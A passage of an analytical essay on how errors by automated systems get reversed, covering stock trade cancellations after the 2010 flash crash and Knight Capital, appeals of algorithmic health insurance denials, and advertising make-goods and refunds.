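Suppose a stock last sold at $40 and a broker's software buys 1,000 shares at $43. The threshold is 5%, or $2, so the trade qualifies for cancellation. If the exchange cancels it, the seller gets the shares back and the buyer gets the $43,000 back. If the software had paid $41.50, the trade would have stood and the buyer would have overpaid by $1,500. In the late session, the $43 trade would also have stood. CODA applies a 30% threshold when an error affects 20 or more stocks within five minutes.

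The deadline for reporting an error is short because a broker with all day to decide could keep the trade if the price moved in its favor and report a mistake if it didn't. According to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, Nasdaq cut the deadline for some early-morning trades to 30 minutes because it feared this kind of abuse. An older SEC order closed a related loophole by barring a broker from withdrawing a complaint unless the other side agrees.

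### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 20 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how a large sale of stock-index futures, contracts that track the whole market, set off the fall. Some firms' trading software shut itself down, and buyers disappeared. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", bids as low as one cent that market makers posted because exchange rules required them always to offer to buy. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded near $40, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds and recovered seconds later.

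That evening the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40 p.m. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, including 227 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of investments whose shares trade like a stock. The cancelled shares were worth $212 million at their 2:40 prices. More than a third of the cancelled trades were at five cents or less. Exchanges had cancelled an average of 118 trades a day over the preceding five weeks. Even on 6 May, the cancellations covered only about 0.3% of the 7.3 million trades between 2:40 and 3:00.

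No rule dictated the 60% line. Exchanges typically used 10% to 20% when an error affected one or a few stocks. A 10% line would have cancelled many trades at genuine prices, since the S&P 500 index fell about 8.5% below the previous day's close. That is a reason for a higher line on such a day, but it doesn't explain why the exchanges chose 60% over 30% or 40%. In *Opening Statement at CFTC-SEC Joint Advisory Committee Meeting*, SEC chair Mary Schapiro (2010) said that the process had not been clear or transparent to the people trading.

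The obvious losers were people who sold at slightly less than 60% below the 2:40 price, because sellers got their shares back only if the drop was more than 60%. In ETFs alone, about 8,000 trades at between 20% and 60% below the 2:40 price were left in place. If each trade was at the middle of its price range, these sellers received roughly $38 million less than they would have at 2:40. Many of them may not have chosen to sell at that moment. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell once a stock falls to a certain price, and on 6 May such orders could execute far below that price.

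Cancellation also hurt some buyers. For example, a trader might have bought 1,000 shares at $10, when the 2:40 price had been $40, and sold them seconds later at $30. The exchange would have cancelled the purchase because it was 75% below the earlier price, but let the sale stand because it was only 25% below. The trader would then have owed 1,000 shares and had to buy them at, say, $39, turning an apparent profit of $20,000 into a loss of $9,000.

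FOW reports that when firms' systems paused during the crash, the firms considered, among other things, whether exchanges might cancel trades before they decided to start again. The crash would have ended sooner if more firms had bought. But a firm has less reason to buy if it expects an exchange to cancel its best purchases afterwards, under a cutoff that nobody has set yet. Discretionary cancellation may therefore have made the bad prices worse before it removed some of them. An exchange that cancels trades can also end up in court, as the crypto exchange Quoine did in Singapore after it reversed trades made by the algorithms of the firm B2C2.

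The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) cancelled no trades. When a stock's price moved far enough, the exchange switched that stock from automatic trading to a manual auction, in which a human market maker looked for more buyers. This was the closest the stock market came to having a person check extreme trades before they took effect, and it left no trades to undo. But comparing cancellations makes the NYSE look better than it should, because most of the affected securities did not trade there. Some critics also argued that its pauses pushed orders onto other exchanges, where they drove prices down further.

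In September 2010 the SEC approved the fixed thresholds in the table as a trial and cut back the exchanges' discretion to depart from them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012, its technicians installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. One technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the consequences of this mistake.

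The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. When orders carrying the reused setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg ran again, and because the counter no longer stopped it, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

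Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

People had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally read such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits or display an alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

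Most of the trades from the Knight Capital malfunction stood. City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the NYSE found irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. One of the six was Wizzard Software, which rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* reports that the exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or above, about a third over the previous close, which is consistent with the 30% threshold for errors in many stocks at once.

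The cancellation rule is based on price, but Knight's mistake was mainly that its software bought and sold far too many shares, mostly at plausible prices. Only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10% in price while Knight made most of the trades.

Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, thought the rules were too harsh. "There's no reason to put a firm at risk" over one big mistake, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). Schapiro disagreed, telling the securities industry that she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*).

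Schapiro had the better argument. The firms on the other side of Knight's trades had done nothing wrong and may already have resold the shares. Cancelling the trades would have moved much of the loss to them. It also would not have helped people who traded with somebody else at prices Knight had distorted.

Knight could also repair the error by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. Programmers call this a compensating action, a second action that offsets the first. It worked fairly well, in that Knight lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Someone will nearly always trade a large company's shares at close to the current price, which limits the cost of an error whether or not an exchange cancels the trades.

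In the review rule, b was close to 1 for Knight because it paid for its own error, which should have made it careful. Suppose a check by a second technician took an hour, cost $100 and caught half of all such errors. With $460 million at stake, the check would have paid for itself if as few as one installation in 2.3 million went this badly wrong. Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

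Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks went on trading with test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Making a firm pay for its errors gives it a reason to prevent them, but the firm may still not know where the next one will come from. The incentive is also limited because a firm can lose no more than it has. Knight survived only because other firms rescued it, and its shareholders lost 70% of their equity.

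### Checks before the trade

Regulators responded to these events mostly with automatic checks that run before a trade. The SEC adopted the first, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and it already applied to Knight when its software failed. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop an order before it leaves if the price or size is out of line, the order looks like a duplicate, or it would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

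Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The account exceeded the limit by billions of dollars while the orders continued. If the limit had been connected, it would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand what had gone wrong.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a simple pause for any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% in five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began replacing it with a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down. Software calculates each stock's average price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it, normally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes so that more buyers or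 sellers can arrive.

For nine years, exchanges could cancel some trades that the price bands allowed. With a reference price of $60, for example, a purchase at $62.50 was within the 5% band but past the 3% threshold for cancellation. Traders had complained about this since 2012. In October 2022, the exchanges began letting trades inside the bands stand in almost all cases. Nasdaq argued in its filing that the bands could be the better protection because they prevent bad trades from happening.

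The remaining exceptions cover cases where the bands are missing or wrong. In the filing's example, a company swaps every ten old shares for one new one. The old shares closed at $5, so a new one should be worth $50, but trading opens at $5 by mistake. The software then sets a band from $4.50 to $5.50 around the wrong price. A senior exchange employee can decide that the correct reference price is $50 and cancel the trades.

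On 3 June 2024, a fault in the publication of price bands let Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appear to trade at $185.10, and the NYSE cancelled the erroneous trades. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) describes the same system of price bands with a few exceptions, and says that it matches the rules of the other US exchanges.

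### Whether cancellation made automation possible

Nasdaq amended its existing rule on cancelling erroneous trades in 1998. FINRA's *Notice to Members 00-10* describes officials' power to cancel trades made through two of Nasdaq's first automated systems, SOES and SelectNet. SOES had been running since 1984, so the rule may not be older than the earliest automation, but it is older than high-speed trading, which accounted for about half of US share volume or more by 2010.

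Software could probably have taken over stock trading even if erroneous trades could not be cancelled. The trades cancelled in May 2010 were worth about $10,000 each at normal prices, so a price that was wrong by 10% would cost $1,000. Under the earlier assumptions that one trade in 1,000 is an error and a reviewer catches half of them, checking such a trade saves an average of 50 cents and costs $20. Review would cost more than it saved on any trade below $400,000, even with no cancellation. Exchanges were also handling about 6,000 trades a second during the crash, too many for people to review, and prices would have changed before anyone had read the order.

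People still decide on large orders. A pension fund manager or broker chooses how much to sell and what strategy to use, and software divides the order into hundreds of small trades that nobody checks. This is what one would expect if trades go unreviewed because little is at stake in each one.

The 2022 change is the best test of whether trades must be reversible before human review can be removed. Exchanges stopped offering cancellation for most trades in normal hours, and in the four years since, nobody has brought human review back. Automatic limits on how wrong a price can be replaced cancellation, and together with the ease of reselling shares they keep most errors cheap. A firm that overpays within those limits bears the loss without compensation.

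Price bands don't apply outside normal hours, and exchanges have kept the power to cancel trades made then. Nasdaq's plan for a night session, described in a 2026 SEC notice, applies the clearly erroneous rule to that session. Overnight traders still run the risk that buyers ran in May 2010, that their trades will be cancelled. On 5 August 2024 Blue Ocean, a venue for trading US shares overnight, broke down during a steep fall in prices and cancelled trades from some 90,000 South Korean accounts. Some of those customers had sold in time, but the cancellations left them still owning the shares.

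## Health insurance claims and the right to appeal

If a health insurer's software wrongly refuses to pay for a scan, the patient gets the bill but has a legal right to contest the refusal. In the United States, that right predates most such software. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) required employers' health plans to give denied claims a "full and fair" review, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 (ACA) let people with private insurance take a denial to an outside reviewer. Health insurance therefore passes the timing test that instant transfers failed, but few patients appeal.

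### How software decides a claim

An insurer can refuse to pay at three points. Prior authorization comes before treatment, when a doctor asks whether the plan will cover it. Concurrent review happens during treatment, for example when a plan decides whether to pay for another week in a nursing home. Claims review comes afterwards, when the clinic sends a bill with codes for the diagnosis and each service.

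Software compares a claim's codes with the plan's rules, and if everything matches, the insurer pays without anyone reading the claim. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that such algorithms have long generated approvals. Newer tools learn from past claims to predict whether a plan will cover a treatment. In a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% used AI or machine learning for some task.

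A doctor usually signs denials made on medical grounds, but the doctor's review may add little. Patients suing the insurer Cigna allege that its PxDx software picked out claims whose treatments did not match preset criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then rejected them in batches without opening the files. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarises the allegation that doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would be about 100 hours of work in total, or five cents per review if a doctor costs $150 an hour. A doctor could hardly have caught an error in 1.2 seconds.

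### Who has to act, and by when

A patient with private insurance first appeals to the insurer that refused to pay, and has 180 days to do so. The insurer then has 30 days to answer if she has not yet had the treatment, 60 days if she has, and 72 hours if the case is urgent. If it refuses again, she has four months to ask for external review by independent medical experts. They normally decide within 45 days, and their decision binds the insurer. External review mainly covers disputes about medical judgment, so it rarely helps someone whose plan excludes a treatment altogether.

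The rules are different for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the federal government pays to cover people who qualify for Medicare, most of them over 65. A member has 65 days to appeal a denial of care, and if the plan upholds the denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. A plan that stops paying for a nursing home stay only has to give two days' notice, and the patient must ask for a fast review by noon on the day before payment ends.

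Unlike a cardholder disputing a charge, a patient appealing a denied claim gets no provisional payment while she waits, and she or her doctor has to assemble the records and argue the case. Many patients don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

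### Denials, appeals and reversals

The fullest public figures come from two sets of federal data. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts claims for treatment already received under plans that individuals buy through HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts requests for approval before treatment.

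| 2024 | Marketplace plans, in-network claims after treatment | Medicare Advantage, prior authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 451 million | 52.8 million |
| Denied, fully or partly | About 85 million (19%) | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 0.3% (at least 262,982) | 11.5% (about 470,000) |
| Share of appeals that reversed the denial, at least in part | About 34% | 80.7% |
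| Reversals per 1,000 denials | About 1 | About 93 |

Marketplace patients filed at least 5,881 external appeals, roughly one for every 14,500 denials.

Clinics can also get a denied claim paid without an appeal. If a clinic's billing staff correct a misspelled name or add a missing code and the insurer then pays, the marketplace data no longer count the claim as denied. If the clinic files a new claim instead, the old one stays among the 85 million denied claims even if the insurer pays the new one. The data don't show how often either happens.

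KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures, for 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials. Marketplace insurers denied 18% and reversed 43%. These figures cover only the largest insurers, which had to publish percentages but not the underlying counts, so the change from 7.7% to 12% in Medicare Advantage does not by itself show that denials rose. KFF also reports that the inspector general of the US health department suggested automatic outside review may lead Medicare Advantage plans to review first appeals more carefully.

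### From a right to a recovery rate

The share of wrong denials that appeals correct is the share that patients appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. If patients appeal 1% of 1,000 wrong denials and half of those appeals succeed, the insurer corrects five and 995 stand. The recovery rate r in the review rule is then 0.005, even though all 1,000 patients had a right to appeal. In the first section's worked example, that rate would raise the loss at which review pays for itself from $40,000 to only about $40,200.

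This calculation requires the appeal rate for wrong denials, but the published rates cover all denials. Patients with strong cases, and their doctors, probably appeal more often than others, so the true recovery rate is probably higher than the one in the last row of the table.

We also can't tell from the reversal rate how many denials were wrong. Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, members appealed 115, and insurers reversed 93 and upheld 22. The 80.7% reversal rate is consistent with any share of wrong denials from about 9%, if the 885 unappealed denials were all correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. For marketplace claims the range is even wider, from 0.1% to 99.8%.

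Even the lower ends of those ranges depend on the assumption that every reversal proves an error. KFF points out that a reversal may only mean that the appeal supplied a document missing from the first request. In 2024, reversal rates ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, which could reflect differences in the insurers' first decisions or in which patients appealed.

Reviewing a random sample of denials gives a better estimate of how many are wrong. In 2022 the inspector general published such a study of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, members appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and a little over eight in ten appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed about 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, appeals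 fixed slightly under half of the wrong denials, and marketplace patients appeal far less often than Medicare Advantage members do.

### Late money and missing care

Appeals can repair a wrong denial well when the patient has already had the treatment. The Cigna lawsuit concerns bills for such treatment. Suzanne Kisting-Leung says that Cigna refused to pay for an ultrasound that its own policy counted as medically necessary. Payment with interest would leave her close to where she should have been, unless the unpaid bill had also harmed her in another way, such as by damaging her credit record.

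In March 2025 the court found that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs. They could still sue for their benefits, but not over the software. The judge let other plaintiffs' lawsuit over the software go forward, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported. Two named plaintiffs remain, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that both sides signed in August. Both sides proposed that arguments over whether the two can represent everyone affected run until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether the allegations about PxDx are true.

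The case against UnitedHealth concerns care that was still under way. The company's nH Predict tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for almost a year of care until he died. A court could still repay the Lokkens. It could do much less for a patient who went home without rehabilitation because the family had no money, since a payment years later can't replace care the patient needed while the bone was healing.

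The complaint alleges a "90% error rate", but Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which is close to the marketplace rate and far below the 11.5% for Medicare Advantage prior authorization as a whole. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the tool only guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In internal documents that Potter cites, the subsidiary that built the tool set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. In May 2026 the court set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. It has since given the plaintiffs more time for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps (U.S. District Court for the District of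 Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

A successful appeal can also come too late. Medicare Advantage plans reversed about 380,000 denials in 2024, and those patients may have waited for care that the plans later agreed to cover. Since January 2026, traditional Medicare has been testing AI for prior authorization of selected services in six states. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous".

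Compensation for missed care is especially weak for people insured through private employers. ERISA generally lets them recover the benefit that the plan owed, but not damages for the illness that followed. It also overrides much of the state law that might have let them recover more. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, calls the combination of automated denials and limited remedies "Kafka-esque". If a plan wrongly refuses a $5,000 treatment and the patient loses the use of a hand, the plan may owe only $5,000, so b in the review rule is low even when the patient wins.

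### Laws that put a clinician back

Medicare Advantage rules already require a health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment. They also bar plans from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's circumstances. States have been writing similar rules for the insurers they regulate. In April 2026, KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions, and the total has since passed a dozen. The table draws on RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), on KFF, and on the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

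| State | When | What a clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Passed in 2025 | Independently review a claim or prior authorization request before the insurer denies it |
| Illinois | Already law | Make any denial based on medical necessity |
| Washington | From 11 June 2026 | Make any denial based on medical necessity |
| Iowa | From 1 July 2026 | Make the final decision to deny, delay or downgrade a prior authorization request |
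| Colorado | From 1 January 2027 | Review a medical necessity denial before the insurer sends it |
| Georgia | From 1 January 2027 | Review and approve any adverse decision |
| Utah | From 1 January 2027 | Base any adverse decision on independent medical judgment |

Illinois has also passed a law on "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. From 2028 a person must review every such decision.

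These rules concern refusals, so approvals can stay automatic. Iowa explicitly allows AI to do the first review of a request, and in June 2025 a group of insurers promised to expand instant approvals by 2027. One reason for treating refusals and approvals differently, according to the review rule, is that a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, while the insurer can spread the cost of a wrong approval over everybody's premiums.

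Most of the laws cover only medical necessity, which accounted for 5% of the reasons that marketplace plans gave for in-network denials in 2024, compared with 25% for administrative problems and 36% for an unexplained "other" category. State laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* that most of the state bills he had seen would require a human to sign off on the AI's decision, but according to the lawsuit, Cigna's doctors were already signing off. A useful law would have to specify what the clinician must read, as Arizona's requirement for an independent review begins to do.

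### Whether insurers automate because few people appeal

Critics argue that insurers automate denials because appeals are rare. If an insurer wrongly refuses a $1,000 claim, at the recovery rate of five in 1,000 it expects to pay back $5 and keep $995. A reviewer who caught the mistake would cost the insurer a salary and the $1,000. For wrongful denials, b is therefore negative, and an insurer that cared only about money would not pay for careful review unless a law or contract required it.

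The rarity of appeals explains why wrongful denials can persist, but it explains automation in general less well. Insurers automated approvals too, and rare appeals give them no reason to do that. HealthCare.gov insurers received about 496 million claims in 2024, and reviewing each by hand for five minutes would have taken over 41 million hours. Appeals were rare across the market, yet denial rates among those insurers ranged from 3% to 36%, so the rarity of appeals can't be the main thing that sets the rate. Federal law also limits what insurers gain from denials, because they must spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement or refund the difference.

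When an insurer runs a health plan with an employer's money, the employer can object to claims the insurer approved, not just those it denied. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that six employers sued UnitedHealth in October over claims they say it should not have approved. An administrator that pays with someone else's money has less reason to check approvals.

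AI may soon provide a test of the critics' claim. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) describes patients using AI to fight denials, which makes appealing easier. If the critics are right, insurers should deny less, or check denials more carefully, as appeals rise. Appeals would have to rise a lot for repayments alone to change insurers' behaviour. If patients appealed 20% of wrong denials instead of 1%, and still won half, the insurer would expect to repay $100 of each $1,000 wrongly denied and keep $900. The cost of answering the appeals might matter more, although insurers can use AI for that too.

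## Advertising make-goods, credits and refunds

After a commercial runs on American television, the buyer and seller compare the audience they agreed on with the audience that watched, and the seller makes good any shortfall. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim has a harder time, because the patient has to notice the mistake and argue about it. The television custom is decades older than automated ad buying, but it mostly did not carry over when software began selling advertising by auction.

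### How a television make-good works

A network sells a commercial slot before anyone knows how many people will watch, so it guarantees a projected audience. Once the ad has run, a measurement company such as Nielsen estimates the real one. If it falls short, the seller either accepts less money or owes make-goods, which are extra ads at no charge, according to CIMM and TVB's *Post Analysis Guidelines for Local TV* (2024). (CIMM is a measurement group for buyers and sellers, and TVB is the local stations' trade association.)

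An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. Suppose an advertiser buys 10 million impressions at $20 per thousand, for a total of $200,000. If the network delivers only 8 million, it owes the advertiser 2 million more, worth $40,000.

Sellers usually owe nothing for small shortfalls. CIMM and TVB recommend that the seller owe nothing if the measured audience is within 10% of the projection. Under that rule, if the network had delivered 9.2 million impressions, the advertiser would have lost $16,000. They also argue that most apparent shortfalls in local television come from Nielsen's small samples rather than from missing viewers, and want buyers to average results over four weeks. The stations would gain from that change, but Nielsen also recommends longer averages.

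Compensating advertisers with airtime costs a network little when it has unsold slots, but much more when it could have sold them. In the 2020–21 season, audiences fell so far that networks ran short of airtime to repay advertisers. One agency executive quoted in MediaPost's *TV Networks Endure Sharp Ratings Declines, Makegoods Are An Issue* put the shortfall at 10% to 15% or more. Advertisers rarely ask for cash. Network and agency staff say this is because marketing departments have nowhere to put the money, but *Is Your Ad Investment Being Held Hostage?*, a blog post from ANA, the US advertisers' association, replies that most finance chiefs would prefer a cheque.

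According to Next TV's *Bad Audience Estimates Hurt Linear Television as Upfronts Approach*, networks tend to overestimate their audiences, and buyers have largely accepted this because a bigger forecast lowers the price per thousand. The make-good therefore helps networks sell ads based on forecast audiences. Even with make-goods, buyers and networks kept negotiating these deals in person for decades.

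### Make-goods in digital contracts

Internet publishers and advertising agencies wrote make-goods into their standard contract. Version 2.0 came out in 2002, according to IAB's *Standard Terms and Conditions for Internet Advertising*, several years before exchanges began auctioning individual display impressions in real time. Version 3.0 is still in use, and the retailer Wayfair (2025) amended it for its own ad sales in September 2025.

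Under 4A's and IAB's *Standard Terms and Conditions for Internet Advertising* (2015), a publisher that expects to deliver less than it promised must normally warn the agency at least 14 days before the campaign ends. The two sides then try to agree on a make-good. If they can't, the agency takes a credit for the undelivered part, or a refund if the advertiser paid in advance. These rules don't cover ads priced by the click, the sales lead or the sale, because the publisher doesn't guarantee their delivery. Google's US terms of November 2021, which it replaced in July 2026, also excluded every ad it sold by auction from make-goods.

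So make-goods survive where people still sign an order for a fixed quantity, but not where software does the buying. The repair explanation predicts the opposite. There is an innocent reason for this, since an auction advertiser pays only for ads that run, and a shortfall leaves the money unspent.

Buyer and seller may also disagree about how many ads ran. Suppose a publisher's server counts 10 million impressions at $20 per thousand and the agency's certified server counts 8 million. Under the standard terms, if the two can't reconcile the counts, the agency can demand a make-good or pay for its own count plus 10%, which comes to $176,000. Under Google's 2021 terms, the advertiser would have paid the full $200,000 and could have claimed a credit for the gap between its own count and 90% of Google's. The credit would have been $20,000, half of the disputed amount, and would have expired after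 60 days.

### Credits for bots and platform faults

Advertisers who pay by the click face a different error, which is being charged for clicks by people or bots with no interest in the product. The industry calls these clicks invalid traffic, and they include accidental taps and a competitor's clicks meant to run up the bill. According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, software filters out most of them before the advertiser gets an invoice. If Google finds more afterwards, it issues a credit "where appropriate and possible". An advertiser who suspects that Google missed some can ask Google's staff to investigate the past 60 days.

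Google had sold clicks by auction since 2002, and Google (2006) mentions credits for invalid clicks as an existing practice in March 2006, which doesn't settle whether the auctions or the credits came first. That summer a judge approved a $90 million settlement with advertisers who said Google had overcharged them. The advertisers got credits worth $4.50 for every $1,000 they had spent, and their lawyers got $30 million in cash, according to JURIST's *Judge approves $90M settlement in Google ‘click fraud’ lawsuit* (2006).

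The contracts limit these remedies. Under Google's 2021 terms, advertisers lost the right to dispute a charge if they didn't claim within 60 days of the invoice. Google capped its liability for a fault at what the customer had owed it over the previous 30 days, and it made "no promise to inform customer of defects or errors". In Australia, where small businesses have stronger legal protection, Google sets the cap at three months' charges or A$25,000, whichever is greater.

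In its notice about the 2026 terms, Google also reminds customers that they must review, approve or remove every campaign and ad that its tools generate. The contract thus leaves human review to the customer, who also pays if the review fails.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives refunds at its "sole discretion". MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* quotes the policy: "If you don't hear from us, we're not giving a refund."

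### Who decides that a refund is due

In August 2025 a federal court approved a $100 million settlement between Google and its advertisers. The advertisers alleged that between 2004 and 2012 Google had charged them for clicks from outside the areas they had chosen and had failed to apply promised discounts. The case took 14 years. No court ruled on whether Google had overcharged anyone, and Google denied doing anything wrong, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Pay $100 Million To Settle Old Ad Lawsuit* (2025). A judge helping with the negotiations proposed terms, and both sides accepted them seven weeks before trial.

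According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Final Settlement Approval* (2025), notices reached about 88% of an estimated 6.6 million advertisers in the class, and 0.75% of the class filed claims. Those claims were worth $24.3 million, and the lawyers received $30 million. The claims rate is in the same range as the 0.3% of denials that marketplace patients appeal, though advertisers only had to fill in a form.

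Meta decides whether to compensate advertisers when its systems fail. *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (AdExchanger, 2025) reports that in late 2025 advertisers said Meta's software was spending a full day's budget, and sometimes 150% of it, in the first hour of the day, often between 1 and 2 a.m. One agency buyer said that large brands that lose six- or seven-figure sums this way get ad credits, while small advertisers have little recourse. Meta said it had fixed a few technical bugs.

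On 23 April 2023, a fault caused Meta to overspend advertisers' budgets by tens of millions of dollars or more. Its representatives told agencies to expect half to two-thirds of that day's spending back, probably as credits. Refunds began on 12 May. Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* cites a Bloomberg report that the amounts were inconsistent and that big spenders, or people with contacts at Meta, had done better in the past.

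An ad credit costs Meta less than a cash refund. If Meta has spare ad space, repaying $1,000 in ads may cost it very little, and the customer has to keep advertising there to benefit. In the review rule, this lower cost puts b, here Meta's share of the cost, well below 1, even when the credit covers the whole loss.

### What an advertiser can see

A refund also depends on someone noticing the error, and the seller usually holds the evidence of it. Meta did not notify the affected accounts after the 2023 fault. AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base* notes that small businesses such as dental practices and cheese shops have no data analyst and probably couldn't tell from their reports that Meta had overspent their budgets. Thousands of them may never have asked for a refund.

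Google won't tell advertisers which clicks it judged invalid, because fraudsters could use that information to evade its filters. That is a fair reason, but it means advertisers can't check Google's decisions. Instead, the Media Rating Council, an independent industry body, accredits Google's defences against invalid traffic for specific services, and a third party audits them every year. Accreditation shows that the process meets the industry's standard, but it doesn't give an error rate. Google also says there is no standard figure for how much invalid traffic is normal.

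Research from outside the accreditation system has been less reassuring. In 2023 Adalytics estimated that about 80% of the video ads Google placed on other companies' sites fell short of the standards it had promised, which Google disputed. In a class action against Meta, advertisers allege that it overstated how many people their ads could reach. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in January 2025. According to ClickFortify (2026), which sells protection against click fraud, that lets roughly three million advertisers seek damages that they put at more than $7 billion. No court has found Meta liable.

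Bad judgement is harder to claim for than counting errors, which both sides recognise as errors. In the 2025 faults, campaigns that normally paid $30 to $60 per thousand impressions to reach likely buyers instead got traffic at around $10, with few sales. Real people had seen the ads, so the impressions were valid, and advertisers found refunds almost impossible to get. Make-goods and credits cover ads that didn't run or that no real person saw, but not software that buys the wrong audience, even though advertisers have handed the choice of audience to the software.

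### Why nobody checks each impression

At $20 per thousand, one impression costs two cents. A reviewer paid $20 an hour who spent five seconds on each would cost 2.8 cents per impression. Checking the 10 million impressions in the earlier example would take almost 14,000 hours and cost about $278,000, more than the campaign. Review would lose money even if every impression were worthless and the reviewer never made a mistake. The cost of review is therefore enough to explain why software buys impressions unchecked, even without make-goods, credits or refunds.

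The small-stakes explanation also fits the fact that people still approve the campaign, its total budget and its daily limit, where a mistake costs thousands of dollars rather than cents. The limit keeps any one error small, as price bands do in the stock market. The worst losses came when the limits failed, as in April 2023, when one fault caused many advertisers to exceed their cost caps at once.

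### The people who see the ads

A single ad impression costs very little, but the ad may reach millions of people. Google credits advertisers when bots click on their ads, but a person who clicks on a fraudulent ad and loses her savings isn't a party to these advertising contracts, so they don't entitle her to compensation.

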